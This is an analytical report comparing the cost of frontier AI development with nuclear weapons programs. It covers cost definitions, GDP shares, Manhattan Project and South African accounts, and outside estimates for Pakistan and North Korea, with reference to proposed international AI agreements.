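# Cost of frontier AI projects compared with nuclear weapons programs

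## What counts as the cost of a project

A frontier AI project is an effort to build AI models about as capable as the best in existence. Such projects now cost billions of dollars, and several writers have proposed international agreements to limit them, often modelled on nuclear arms control. If such an agreement came into force, with penalties for states that break it, which states could pay to break it? Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s a handful of them have paid for these weapons, some in secret and some under sanctions, and their spending gives a rough idea of the burden a determined state will bear.

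No such regime exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the full draft text of one led by the United States and China, but concedes that the political will for it is missing. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and invited other developers to commit to the same aim.

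The record of nuclear weapons programs is good evidence of what governments have managed to pay, but much weaker evidence of whether a given government would want to. A state could have ample funds for a forbidden AI project and no reason to start one. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) compares three large American efforts by their funding, but also by how threatened the country felt, how clear the goal was and who would use the result.

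### What each kind of project has to buy

A nuclear weapons program has to obtain fissile material, design a weapon and find a way to deliver it. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium in which a chain reaction can run fast enough to explode. A state gets it either by enriching natural uranium, which takes a large industrial plant, or by making plutonium in a reactor and separating it chemically. Producing fissile material took most of the money in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, published by Brookings, attributes more than four-fifths of spending through 1945 to the two production sites, Oak Ridge for uranium and Hanford for plutonium, and about 4% to Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs.

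Accounts can easily omit the cost of delivery, meaning aircraft or missiles, because the armed forces often pay for it from another budget. Brookings, for instance, leaves out what the Army Air Forces spent modifying 46 B-29 bombers and training the unit that flew them.

An AI project must first buy chips. A training run, the single long computation that produces a model, needs thousands of specialised chips working together. These networked chips, with their building and power supply, are called a cluster. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The project also needs electricity, researchers and engineers, data for the model to learn from, and a lot of extra computing for experiments, since nobody knows in advance which designs will work at full scale.

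Staff are a large part of the cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost when company shares were counted as pay. Electricity accounted for only 2% to 6%. That figure somewhat understates the importance of electricity, because a large cluster needs a power supply that may take years to arrange and that a foreign intelligence service can look for.

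The cost of either kind of project depends on its goal. One test device costs far less than an arsenal. Brookings' *Atomic Audit*, a history of American nuclear spending from 1940 to the late 1990s, puts the total at more than $5 trillion in 1996 dollars, including research, production, deployment, command systems, defences and dismantling. Similarly, an AI project may aim only to finish a model, or also to run it for many users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. A state that wanted to use its model across an army or a civil service would need chips for that too.

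### Run cost, capital cost and program cost

People use "what the model cost" for three quite different sums.

- **Run cost** is the cost charged to one training run. It counts only the part of the chips' life that the run uses up, plus electricity.
- **Capital cost** is the full price of the chips, buildings and power equipment. The owner has to pay it before any run can start.
- **Program cost** is everything spent to reach the goal, including failed attempts, experiments, staff and infrastructure.

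Different ways of counting a project's cost can give very different totals. Suppose a state wants one frontier model within two years. It constructs a building with its own power supply and fills it with chips in the second year. Until then, it rents computing abroad for experiments and a failed trial run. The figures for this example are invented and are in billions of today's dollars.

| Item | Year one | Year two |
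|---|---|---|
| Building and power equipment | 1.5 | 0 |
| Chips, servers and networking | 0 | 4.0 |
| Rented computing for experiments and the failed run | 1.5 | 0 |
| Staff (600 people at $500,000 a year) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Data, electricity and repairs | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The program cost is $8.0 billion and the capital cost is $5.5 billion. The run cost depends on how quickly chips lose value. Cottier and colleagues assume that old chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones come out. They use a straight-line approximation, in which a run costs about 32% of the hardware's value for each full year of use. If the final run lasts 90 days, it uses up about 8% of the hardware's $4 billion value, or $320 million. Electricity adds $30 million, which brings the run cost to $350 million. The capital cost is about 16 times as large, and the program cost about 23 times.

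The gap is similarly large in real projects. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, both in 2023 dollars. The hardware figure excludes the building.

The price of a final training run also leaves out the cost of experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of three companies' final runs with their total spending on R&D computing. The final runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese firms, Z.ai and MiniMax. The price of the final run would therefore have to be multiplied by roughly four to ten to cover R&D computing alone. A latecomer may need to spend less on experiments, since it can copy what others have found to work. MiniMax's higher share fits that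 idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. When the Manhattan Project began, it was similarly unclear which route to fissile material would work, so the project paid for both.

Which cost matters depends on who is paying. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent it from cloud companies, which pay the capital cost. A state that wants to break a regime's rules could hardly count on renting, so it would have to pay the capital cost of its own cluster. But a state that already had a large cluster doing lawful work could use those chips for a forbidden run, and would face little more than the cost of the run and any penalties that followed. Scher and colleagues' plan leaves existing chips in place under monitoring, and they concede that a country deciding to flout the agreement might need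 little time to do it.

### Measuring the burden on an economy

A project's cost means little unless we compare it with the size of the economy paying for it. Peak-year share is spending in the most expensive year divided by that year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Cumulative share is the whole program's cost divided by one year's GDP. If the invented state has a GDP of $500 billion, its peak-year share is 0.9% and its cumulative share is 1.6%. The run cost alone would be 0.07% of GDP, which almost any government could afford.

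Peak-year and cumulative shares of GDP can rank projects differently. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each reached 0.4% of American GDP in their peak year, but Apollo cost more than four times as much in total after inflation because it lasted 14 fiscal years rather than five. The peak-year share is the better guide to strain on a budget, and the cumulative share is the better guide to how long a government must sustain its support. Share of government spending is a third measure. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal outlays and Apollo took 2.2%, because wartime budgets were much larger relative to the economy.

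Comparing spending across decades also involves choosing whether to adjust old sums for inflation or to calculate what sum would take the same share of today's economy. Casey Dreier, who compiled the American lunar effort's spending for The Planetary Society, did both. The effort cost $28.0 billion at the time. That is $326.0 billion when adjusted for inflation to 2024, while an equal share of the 2020 economy would have been $717.4 billion. The economy-share figure is more than twice the inflation-adjusted one because the economy has grown much faster than prices.

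Inflation corrections are also inconsistent. Brookings in effect multiplies Manhattan Project spending by 11.4 to convert it to 1996 dollars. The Congressional Research Service multiplies it by 10 to convert it to 2008 dollars, although its multiplier should be larger because prices rose between 1996 and 2008. Using shares of GDP avoids most of this problem when the question is affordability.

Measuring a project's cost as a share of GDP is harder outside the United States, because there is more than one way to convert another country's GDP into dollars. The market exchange rate is the rate at which banks trade currencies. Purchasing power parity adjusts for the lower prices of haircuts, rents and building work in poorer countries, which makes their economies look larger. Suppose a state has $4 billion of hardware and a GDP of $500 billion at the market rate, or $1,250 billion at purchasing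 power parity. The hardware is then 0.8% of GDP by the first measure and 0.3% by the second.

The cost of an AI project that imports its chips should be measured against GDP at market exchange rates, because foreign sellers want dollars and low prices at home don't make the chips cheaper. Purchasing power parity suits what a project buys locally, such as concrete, guards and most salaries, though perhaps not the salaries of leading AI researchers, who can find work abroad. It is a useful check on the local part of an AI project's cost. It is more relevant to a nuclear program that digs its own tunnels and trains its own engineers, since much of that spending is local. An AI project in a state that makes its own chips falls somewhere in between.

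### Covert and defiant projects

A covert project is one whose existence the state hides, while a defiant project is one that the state pursues openly, or continues after discovery, despite penalties. The two face different obstacles, which affects their costs.

A state that secretly continues prohibited AI work during an agreement has to spend money on avoiding detection, which adds to the project's budget. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists ways to find such work. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Intelligence agencies would trace chip sales, watch power consumption and encourage whistleblowers. A state that wanted thousands of chips in secret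 would have to buy them through smugglers or front companies, hide the building and its power supply, and keep its staff quiet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for states that spend billions of dollars to get around verification, but that figure is an assumption about how hard an adversary might try, and nobody has measured it.

A state that openly defies the others doesn't need to conceal its project, but it faces their response. Scher and colleagues list export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, sanctions, visa bans and, if those fail, unspecified action to disrupt the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would similarly cut off non-members from the most advanced chips. The project bears some of the cost of such measures, because it must use worse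 chips or pay more for good ones. The rest falls on exporters, banks and households and isn't counted in the program's cost, so a project with a low recorded cost can still be ruinous for the country.

If a covert project is discovered and the state continues it, the project becomes a defiant one. The state then bears the cost of sanctions on top of what it has already spent on secrecy.

### How far to trust the figures

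Published government accounts are the best evidence on nuclear costs, but even for the Manhattan Project, the yearly cost of each facility is apparently unknown, according to Brookings. Where a government has published nothing, outsiders have to guess. Studies comparing many countries can show whether richer states were more likely to build weapons, but they provide little evidence of what any one program cost.

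Engineering models estimate the cost of AI projects from chip prices and assumptions about how long the chips ran. Cottier and colleagues tried two such methods, and one gave costs about twice as high as the other on average. Company figures vary more in quality. Epoch AI took OpenAI's 2024 computing bill from reports on documents shown to investors. Those documents relied on projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI warns against treating the numbers as completely reliable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares, is a more formal source, but it is preliminary and the US securities regulator has not vouched for its accuracy.

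Even in good accounts, a net loss can include more than spending. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* in Hindustan Times. Its computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion.

The figures for secrecy and sanctions are the weakest. Scher and colleagues think it likely that no large secret state-run AI facility exists yet, so estimates of what one would cost are based on scenarios and analogies with other forbidden programs.

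## Accounts of the Manhattan Project and South Africa's bomb program

The United States and South Africa have both published cost figures for their first nuclear weapons. The American figures include costs for individual factories. The South African figures are mostly totals published in the 1990s, after the government had dismantled its weapons, with little explanation of what they cover.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

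The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion in nominal dollars by the end of 1945. The table uses Brookings' total for each site. The split between "plant" and "operations" comes from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, as reported in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013).

| Item | Cost to end of 1945 (millions of then-year dollars) | Share of total | Plant as share of the item |
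|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Hewlett and Anderson don't define "plant" or "operations." Wellerstein's best guess is that plant means construction and other one-off purchases, and operations means wages, electricity and other running costs. If so, nearly three-quarters of the money went into setting the project up.

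Most of that construction was for fissile material. Oak Ridge had three plants for enriching uranium, each using a different physical process, and Hanford had the reactors and chemical works for plutonium. Building these facilities cost $1.11 billion, or 59% of the project's spending. The largest enrichment plant, K-25, cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. Wellerstein concludes that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of research. He thinks wartime Germany was never close to a bomb because it never got as far as building the necessary industry, even though its physicists weren't far behind in their understanding.

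Heavy spending on factories makes the cost of a single bomb hard to define. The project had produced four bombs or test devices by August 1945, so Brookings gives an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. A fifth would have cost far less because the factories were already built. Wellerstein says nobody seems to have kept track of how much less. Similarly, a state that has bought an AI cluster can train a second model without buying another cluster.

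Wellerstein puts the Manhattan Project's workforce at around 130,000, or about one American in a thousand, and cites research that found the project used about 0.9% of the country's electricity.

### The peak year and the whole project as shares of GDP

The Congressional Research Service puts spending on the Manhattan Project through 1946 at $2.2 billion in then-year dollars. In 2008 dollars, the project cost an average of $4 billion a year over five fiscal years. Epoch AI has since used the project's spending in its peak year, 0.4% of GDP, to estimate the budget of a hypothetical American AI project on the same scale.

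The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946, which seems inconsistent with other figures. Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure* shows that spending peaked in mid-1944 and fell during 1945, and Brookings also treats 1944 as the most expensive year. The project's cumulative spending rose by only about $0.3 billion during 1946, or 0.13% of that year's GDP. But the 0.4% share is plausible for 1944. It implies that the project spent about $0.9 billion that year, a little under half of its total to the end of 1945.

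The project's cumulative share is higher. Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost* lists American GDP for each year of the war, including $224.4 billion for 1944. The two shares are then:

- Peak-year share: $0.9 billion ÷ $224.4 billion = 0.4%
- Cumulative share: $1.89 billion ÷ $224.4 billion = 0.84%

The cumulative share is about twice as large because slightly more than half the money was spent in other years. The two shares are equal if a project spends everything in one year, but the cumulative share is ten times the yearly one if the project spreads the same sum evenly over ten years and GDP stays the same. Counting the Manhattan Project's spending through the end of 1946 raises its cumulative share to about 1.0%. Moneyzine also divides the cost by the combined GDP of all five years and gets 0.18%, an average yearly burden that understates the strain in 1944.

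The United States could hide spending on this scale because the war budget was so large. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who asked about the project. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about what the money was for. If federal spending had been a fifth of GDP, as is more usual in peacetime, the project would have taken 2% of federal spending at its peak rather than 1%, and would have been harder to conceal.

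### What the total leaves out

The aircraft are the most obvious omission. Brookings leaves out B-29 work that cost $76 million, which is tiny compared with the project's $21.6 billion (both in 1996 dollars). But the $76 million doesn't include building the bombers. Wellerstein roughly estimates that the whole B-29 fleet cost $2.5 billion in wartime dollars, more than the atomic bomb, based on a production run of 3,970 aircraft at about $640,000 each. That estimate excludes research and development.

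The share of the $2.5 billion that counts as a cost of the bomb is a matter of judgment. The United States bought the B-29 mainly for conventional bombing and would have built it anyway. At the same unit price, the 46 modified aircraft cost only about $29 million. A state with no suitable aircraft or missile would have to pay for much more than 46 airframes.

The Manhattan Project accounts for less than 0.4% of the more than $5 trillion that American nuclear weapons had cost by the late 1990s. NTI's *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs US Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes 7% of the total to building the weapons and 55.7% to deploying them.

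### Why the first bombs were so expensive

Much of the expense came from paying for several routes to fissile material at once. The three enrichment plants cost $1.01 billion. The heavy water plants cost another $27 million and were built in case graphite, the material chosen to slow neutrons in the Hanford reactors, proved unsuitable. With hindsight, the plutonium route would have been enough, since plutonium fuelled both the first test device and the Nagasaki bomb. Without the enrichment and heavy water plants, the total would have been about $860 million, or 45% of the actual figure. This estimate is rough because a plutonium-only project would also have needed less housing and power at Oak Ridge. No one could have chosen that route with confidence in 1942.

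Haste added to the cost. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, engineers skipped the usual small pilot plants, and the full-size factories then had shutdowns and needed long troubleshooting. Speed also took priority over saving uranium. After the test in July 1945, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, suggested reworking the uranium in the first bomb into several bombs of a more efficient design. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because it would take too long, as Wellerstein recounts.

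The Manhattan Project's early planners greatly underestimated its cost. Their first estimate, cited by the Congressional Research Service, was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was about 15 times as large, although it covered two more years. Later nuclear states at least knew that a bomb was possible and roughly which methods worked.

### South Africa's published totals

South Africa completed six nuclear weapons in secret by 1989, dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, and admitted to them in March 1993. All six were gun-type weapons, like the Hiroshima bomb. In this design, which is the simplest, a charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another.

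Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, says the program cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. Another published figure is 700 million to 800 million rand. When the government disclosed the program, the Los Angeles Times article *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* described a $250 million effort begun in 1974. Because 800 million rand was worth about $250 million in early 1993, the two higher figures may well be the same estimate.

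The dollar figures for South Africa's program are misleading because the rand fell from more than a dollar in 1980 to about 30 cents by the mid-1990s. Converting the whole cost at the later rate makes the early spending look much smaller than it was, especially for anything the program had to import.

Stumpf doesn't explain what his total includes, but the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, provides part of the breakdown, drawing on interviews with South African officials. It reports that Armscor, the state arms company that built the weapons from about 1980, spent around 10 million rand a year on them in the early 1980s and 20 million to 25 million a year by the end. New buildings and an upgrade of the old one cost another 36 million. Over nine years, that comes to between 126 million and 261 million rand, or 19% to 38% of Stumpf's total.

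Most of the rest probably went on highly enriched uranium, as the American accounts suggest. But the total may exclude the cost of building the enrichment plant, known as the Y-Plant, which South Africa built between 1971 and 1977. If Stumpf's "ten years" ended when the program did, in about 1989, they began after the plant was finished. The Y-Plant also made fuel for a research reactor and test fuel for a power station, so even with complete accounts, one would have to decide how much of the plant's cost to attribute to the bomb.

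The records are unlikely to settle this, because officials shredded most of the classified documents before the announcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, later spent almost two years checking South Africa's declared stock of uranium for missing material, but it wasn't checking what the program had spent. The low cost also supported Stumpf's argument that money alone won't stop a reasonably advanced country from building a bomb.

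### South Africa's share of GDP

The share of GDP depends heavily on the year used, because inflation was high. South Africa's GDP was about 60 billion rand in 1980, 125 billion in 1985 and 250 billion in 1989, with much of the growth due to rising prices. The table divides Stumpf's 680 million rand by each of these three GDP figures.

| GDP year used | Whole program | Average year (68 million rand) |
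|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1985 | 0.54% | 0.05% |
| 1989 | 0.27% | 0.03% |

The 1985 figures are the most reasonable because 1985 is near the middle of the program. Using the higher total of 800 million rand raises the program's cumulative cost from 0.54% to 0.64% of 1985 GDP. The peak-year share can't be calculated because no yearly accounts exist, but if the most expensive year cost twice the average, it would have taken only about 0.1% of GDP.

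South Africa's program appears to have cost about one-hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project in dollars. The gap is much smaller as a share of the economy, with cumulative spending of roughly 0.5% for South Africa and 0.8% for the United States. The yearly burden differed more, because the United States spent most of its money in about three years and South Africa took ten.

### Why South Africa could do it cheaply

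South Africa needed only a handful of simple bombs because its aims were modest. If the country faced defeat, the government planned to reveal the weapons to Western powers in the hope that they would intervene. It built less than one bomb a year, which matched the Y-Plant's output of highly enriched uranium. Each bomb needed about 55 kilograms, and the plant made only about 400 kilograms in its lifetime. The air force modified its existing Buccaneer bombers to deliver the weapons.

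According to Barletta and Ellington's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1999), about 1,000 people worked on the program over its lifetime, with about 400 at its height. Tight funding affected the research. Armscor considered a 12-million-rand enclosed arena for testing a more advanced design, but an official told the Institute for Science and International Security that the program might not have been able to afford it.

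The program also had resources it didn't have to pay for. South Africa mined its own uranium. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States and European countries trained its nuclear staff, and the United States supplied a research reactor. A country without these resources would have spent more, as would one that wanted missiles.

Secrecy seems to have added more time than expense. Armscor put its windowless main weapons building inside a vehicle-testing site and screened it from a nearby road with an earth bank. Staff moved uranium at night. They had to make many parts themselves because they couldn't risk ordering them. This and strict safety rules slowed the work. The first weapon to meet Armscor's own standards came in August 1987, more than five years after its first device.

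South Africa's government didn't try to hide its enrichment plant, which was probably the most expensive part of the program. By 1970 too many people knew about the enrichment work, so ministers announced it and described it as commercial. A covert AI project might do something similar, since a large data centre has many lawful uses and can be easier to explain than to conceal. The government couldn't describe its test site in the Kalahari Desert as commercial. A Soviet satellite found the site in 1977, and South Africa abandoned it within weeks under diplomatic pressure.

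The published totals probably exclude what sanctions cost the rest of the country. According to Stumpf, the United States refused in 1976 to deliver reactor fuel that South Africa had already paid for, and kept the money until 1981. The national electricity company lost a substantial amount on uranium that it had paid to have enriched in the United States and then couldn't export. South Africa built a second, much larger enrichment plant to fuel its power station, but closed the plant in 1995 because it was too expensive to run. The bomb program was responsible for only part of these costs, because many sanctions were a response to apartheid and would have been imposed anyway.

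### Applying the figures to a future project

The percentages of GDP in both sets of accounts show what governments were willing to spend, which may be well below what they could have afforded. American leaders set no firm limit on the Manhattan Project, so 0.4% of GDP is what the work required in its most expensive year. South Africa's president did limit the program to seven weapons in 1985, partly because of its rising cost, but spending of around 0.05% of GDP a year was well below what the economy could bear.

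The two bomb programs are still useful for scale. The invented state in the previous section had a GDP of $500 billion and spent $4.6 billion on AI in its second year. It would have spent $2 billion at the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP, and about $270 million at South Africa's average share. Its AI project would take more than twice the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak, in a country that might not be at war.

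The Manhattan Project and South Africa's program are also a biased sample, because both succeeded. Iraq, which Stumpf mentions, never finished a bomb, though its program reportedly cost many times as much as South Africa's. A planner who looked only at South Africa would underestimate the risk of spending a great deal and getting nothing.

The biggest difference between the two technologies is how long an old design stays useful. South Africa spent the 1980s building a type of weapon that the United States had used in 1945, and it could do so cheaply because a 40-year-old design still served its purpose. A state that only wanted to match an older AI model could save money in the same way, but one that wanted to match the best existing model would have to meet a higher standard every few months.

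## Outside estimates of the Pakistani and North Korean programs

South Africa published little about the cost of its bombs, but Pakistan and North Korea have published no accounts. Every figure for their programs is either an insider's claim that nobody can audit or an outsider's estimate. Some outsiders have added up the budgets of organisations that do nuclear work. Others have assumed that a fixed percentage of military spending goes on nuclear weapons, or have used prices from other countries' programs. Some estimates cover building the first plants and bombs, while others cover one year of running an arsenal with its missiles.

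### What Pakistan paid to get started

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told scientists to build a bomb in 1972, after a heavy defeat by India, and the country first tested one in 1998, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Pakistani Nuclear Program* (2018). An often-repeated figure for the start-up cost, $450 million, comes from a later description of a budget request. The economist Asim Bashir Khan, in *The Price of Nonconventional Security* (2016), takes it from M. A. Chaudhri, who wrote in *Defence Journal* in 2006 that Bhutto received the request on 15 February 1975. The money was for refining and converting uranium, a production complex at Dera Ghazi Khan, a weapons design program, and a centrifuge plant at Kahuta to enrich uranium.

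The $450 million is therefore what the program's managers asked for, as reported 31 years later. No published budget shows how much Bhutto approved or what the work eventually cost. The Manhattan Project's first estimate was far too low, and this one may have been too.

A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who took charge of the Kahuta laboratory in 1976, reportedly claimed that its annual budget in 1990 was about $20 million to $25 million. The economist Khan cites a 2009 television interview for this figure. Nothing published confirms this claim either, and A. Q. Khan may have wanted his laboratory to look cheap.

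The economist is sceptical of the Kahuta figure because it looks so small beside the 1975 request for $450 million. But he converts that request to $17.2 billion in 2015 dollars, when it should be about $2 billion, since American prices rose a little over fourfold between 1975 and 2015. He may have applied Pakistani inflation to an amount in dollars. Without the conversions, the two claims are compatible, though either could still be false. Spending $20 million to $25 million a year from 1976 to 1990 would total $300 million to $375 million, which is less than the amount requested for Kahuta and everything else.

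Other figures for the early program vary enormously:

- Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that Bhutto obtained $300 million from friendly Arab states and that it wasn't enough. This is money received, so it gives little idea of the total cost.
- NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011) is the source for an unnamed official's claim, quoted by Khan, that Pakistan had spent $3.2 billion on nuclear weapons and missiles over 32 years. NTI warns that it couldn't verify many of the claims it lists.
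- Hari Sud, a columnist whose breakdown Khan reproduces, put the cost from 1978 to 1989 at $12 billion, including $5 billion for equipment.

Sud's figure is the least believable. He allows $2 billion for 12,000 scientists and engineers over nine years, or about $18,500 each per year. Khan's own estimate for 2014–15 implies average pay of about $3,200 for the program's staff, though that average includes many lower-paid workers. A billion dollars a year would also have been around 3% of Pakistan's GDP in the mid-1980s, about eight times the Manhattan Project's share of US GDP in its peak year.

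The official's $3.2 billion fits better with what two Pakistani generals said. Zia Mian reports in *Pakistan*, a chapter on the country's arsenal, that Mahmud Ali Durrani, a retired general, put yearly spending at $300 million to $400 million in 2001. General Pervez Musharraf, then president, said in 2004 that the government had spent more on the program in the previous three or four years than in the 30 years before. Four years at Durrani's rate would cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, so the earlier 30 years would have cost less than that, and the two periods together no more than $3.2 billion. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and all three claims come from people with ties to the same government, so they may not be independent.

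If Pakistan spent $450 million to start its program, that was about 4% of its 1975 GDP of roughly $11 billion. But the work took many years, and the economy grew quickly in dollar terms. The same total was 1.9% of 1980 GDP, which was about $24 billion, or a little over 0.1% of that GDP a year if spread evenly over 15 years. Nobody has published enough to calculate a peak-year share.

### Estimates of Pakistan's yearly spending

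Later estimates cover the cost of operating an existing arsenal, so they can't be added to the $450 million or compared with it directly. In *World Spending on Nuclear Weapons Surpasses $1 Trillion per Decade*, a study for the disarmament group Global Zero, Blair and Brown (2011) used a 2009 report by an investigative journalist to calculate $300 million for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and $481 million for missiles. The total of $781 million was about 10% of Pakistan's defence budget.

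Blair and Brown define "core cost" as the cost of developing, buying and operating weapons, delivery vehicles and command systems. Their "full cost" adds items such as environmental damage, health costs and missile defence. For Pakistan, they give a core cost of $0.8 billion and a full cost of $1.8 billion in 2010, rising to $1.8 billion and $2.2 billion in 2011. It is hard to believe that core cost rose by $1 billion in a year.

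The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that even total defence spending is hard to measure in Pakistan and North Korea, which makes their nuclear spending nearly impossible to estimate. Global Zero replied that these programs are too small for errors to matter much. That is reasonable for a worldwide total of about $100 billion, but the errors still matter for an estimate of Pakistan's spending alone.

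Khan tried to build an estimate from published data for 2014–15. He added three items:

- $600.2 million for the atomic energy commission, the nuclear regulator and the space agency
- $171.7 million for nuclear-related imports, which he took to represent Kahuta
- $380.8 million for 120,000 staff, based on their share of the armed forces' personnel costs

Khan's figures add up to about $1.15 billion, which he gives as $1.1 billion. The total includes some spending on civilian nuclear power. Most of the imports, $125.1 million, fall under a customs category that also covers dryers, filters and purifying machinery, so a large part of that money may have had nothing to do with uranium. The staff number comes from Blair and Brown. Mian cites a report of about 70,000 professional staff in the whole strategic weapons complex, and using that number would cut the staff cost to about $220 million.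 But Khan's sum leaves out domestic non-staff spending by Kahuta and the missile makers.

The highest estimate, $2.5 billion a year, comes from a 2014 article by Mian and M. V. Ramana. Khan considers it exaggerated and complains that it lacks supporting data.

The most recent estimate is by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a campaign group that publishes yearly figures for all nine nuclear-armed states. In its report *Premeditated*, ICAN (2026) assumes that Pakistan spends 10% of its military budget on nuclear weapons. For 2025, that is 358 billion rupees, which ICAN converts to $1.5 billion at about 240 rupees to the dollar. The rupee traded at around 280 for most of 2025, which would lower the estimate to about $1.3 billion. ICAN's previous edition gave $1.1 billion for 2024.

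ICAN supports the 10% figure with a 2016 parliamentary report, which it says put the nuclear share at 9.8% of the official military budget. But ICAN applies the 10% to a broader total that includes pensions, which by Mian's figures would have added about a quarter to the official budget in 2021–22.

Several of these estimates depend on one another, and much of their apparent agreement traces back to a single journalist's report. Khan says his $1.1 billion estimate agrees with Blair and Brown's $781 million and with an $800 million estimate by Mian. Mian's chapter gives the same $800 million, credits it to Blair and Brown, and cites Khan's paper as roughly consistent.

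Mian warns that the program's cost "cannot be estimated with any reliability". Outsiders don't know the scale or history of the work, or how much foreign help it received. China, for example, supplied a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons, according to A. Q. Khan. Military and economic aid also freed up money for the program. The United States gave Pakistan about $34 billion between 2002 and 2020. That averages about $1.8 billion a year, which is more than most estimates of Pakistan's nuclear spending.

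Even the size of Pakistan's arsenal, which is better documented than its cost, is uncertain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, estimate that the country has about 170 warheads, but they have less confidence in that number than in their figures for most other nuclear states. They also warn that Indian and Pakistani media often exaggerate, so any cost figure that began in a newspaper warrants caution.

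### Pakistan's share of GDP

The table divides each yearly estimate by Pakistan's GDP at market exchange rates. The GDP figures are rounded, and later revisions have changed some of them by about a tenth.

| Estimate | Year | Yearly spending (billions of then-year dollars) | GDP (billions of dollars) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durrani, reported by Mian | 2001 | 0.3–0.4 | 80 | 0.4–0.5% |
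| Blair and Brown, core cost | 2010 | 0.8 | 190 | 0.4% |
| Blair and Brown, full cost | 2010 | 1.8 | 190 | 0.9% |
| Blair and Brown, core to full cost | 2011 | 1.8–2.2 | 220 | 0.8–1.0% |
| Mian and Ramana, reported by Khan | 2012 | 2.5 | 230 | 1.1% |
| Khan | 2014–15 | 1.1 | 280 | 0.4% |
| ICAN | 2025 | 1.3–1.5 | 410 | 0.3–0.4% |

Khan's paper gives the nuclear share as about 1% of GDP, which doesn't match his own cost estimate. His $1.1 billion is about 0.4%.

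The estimates range from 0.3% to 1.1% of GDP, and much of the spread depends on whether they include health and environmental costs. The estimates near 0.4% aren't strong evidence for that number. The sources that use the 10% rule put Pakistan's military spending at about 3% to 4% of GDP, so the rule gives a nuclear share of 0.3% to 0.4% regardless of what the program actually spends. Durrani's suggestion that Pakistan might need to spend 0.5% of GDP for at least ten years is also indirect, because he took it from an estimate for India.

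If 0.4% is roughly right, Pakistan has spent about the same share of GDP every year as the United States spent in the Manhattan Project's most expensive year. The comparison is loose because Pakistan's figure includes missiles and arsenal upkeep.

### Pricing North Korea's program by analogy

The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a state-run institute in Seoul, estimated that North Korea had spent up to $1.6 billion on its nuclear program since the 1970s, according to the Associated Press' *How impoverished North Korea finances testing spree* (2022). KIDA looked at nuclear programs in other countries and priced North Korea's known facilities and tests. It reported the results to a South Korean lawmaker in September 2022.

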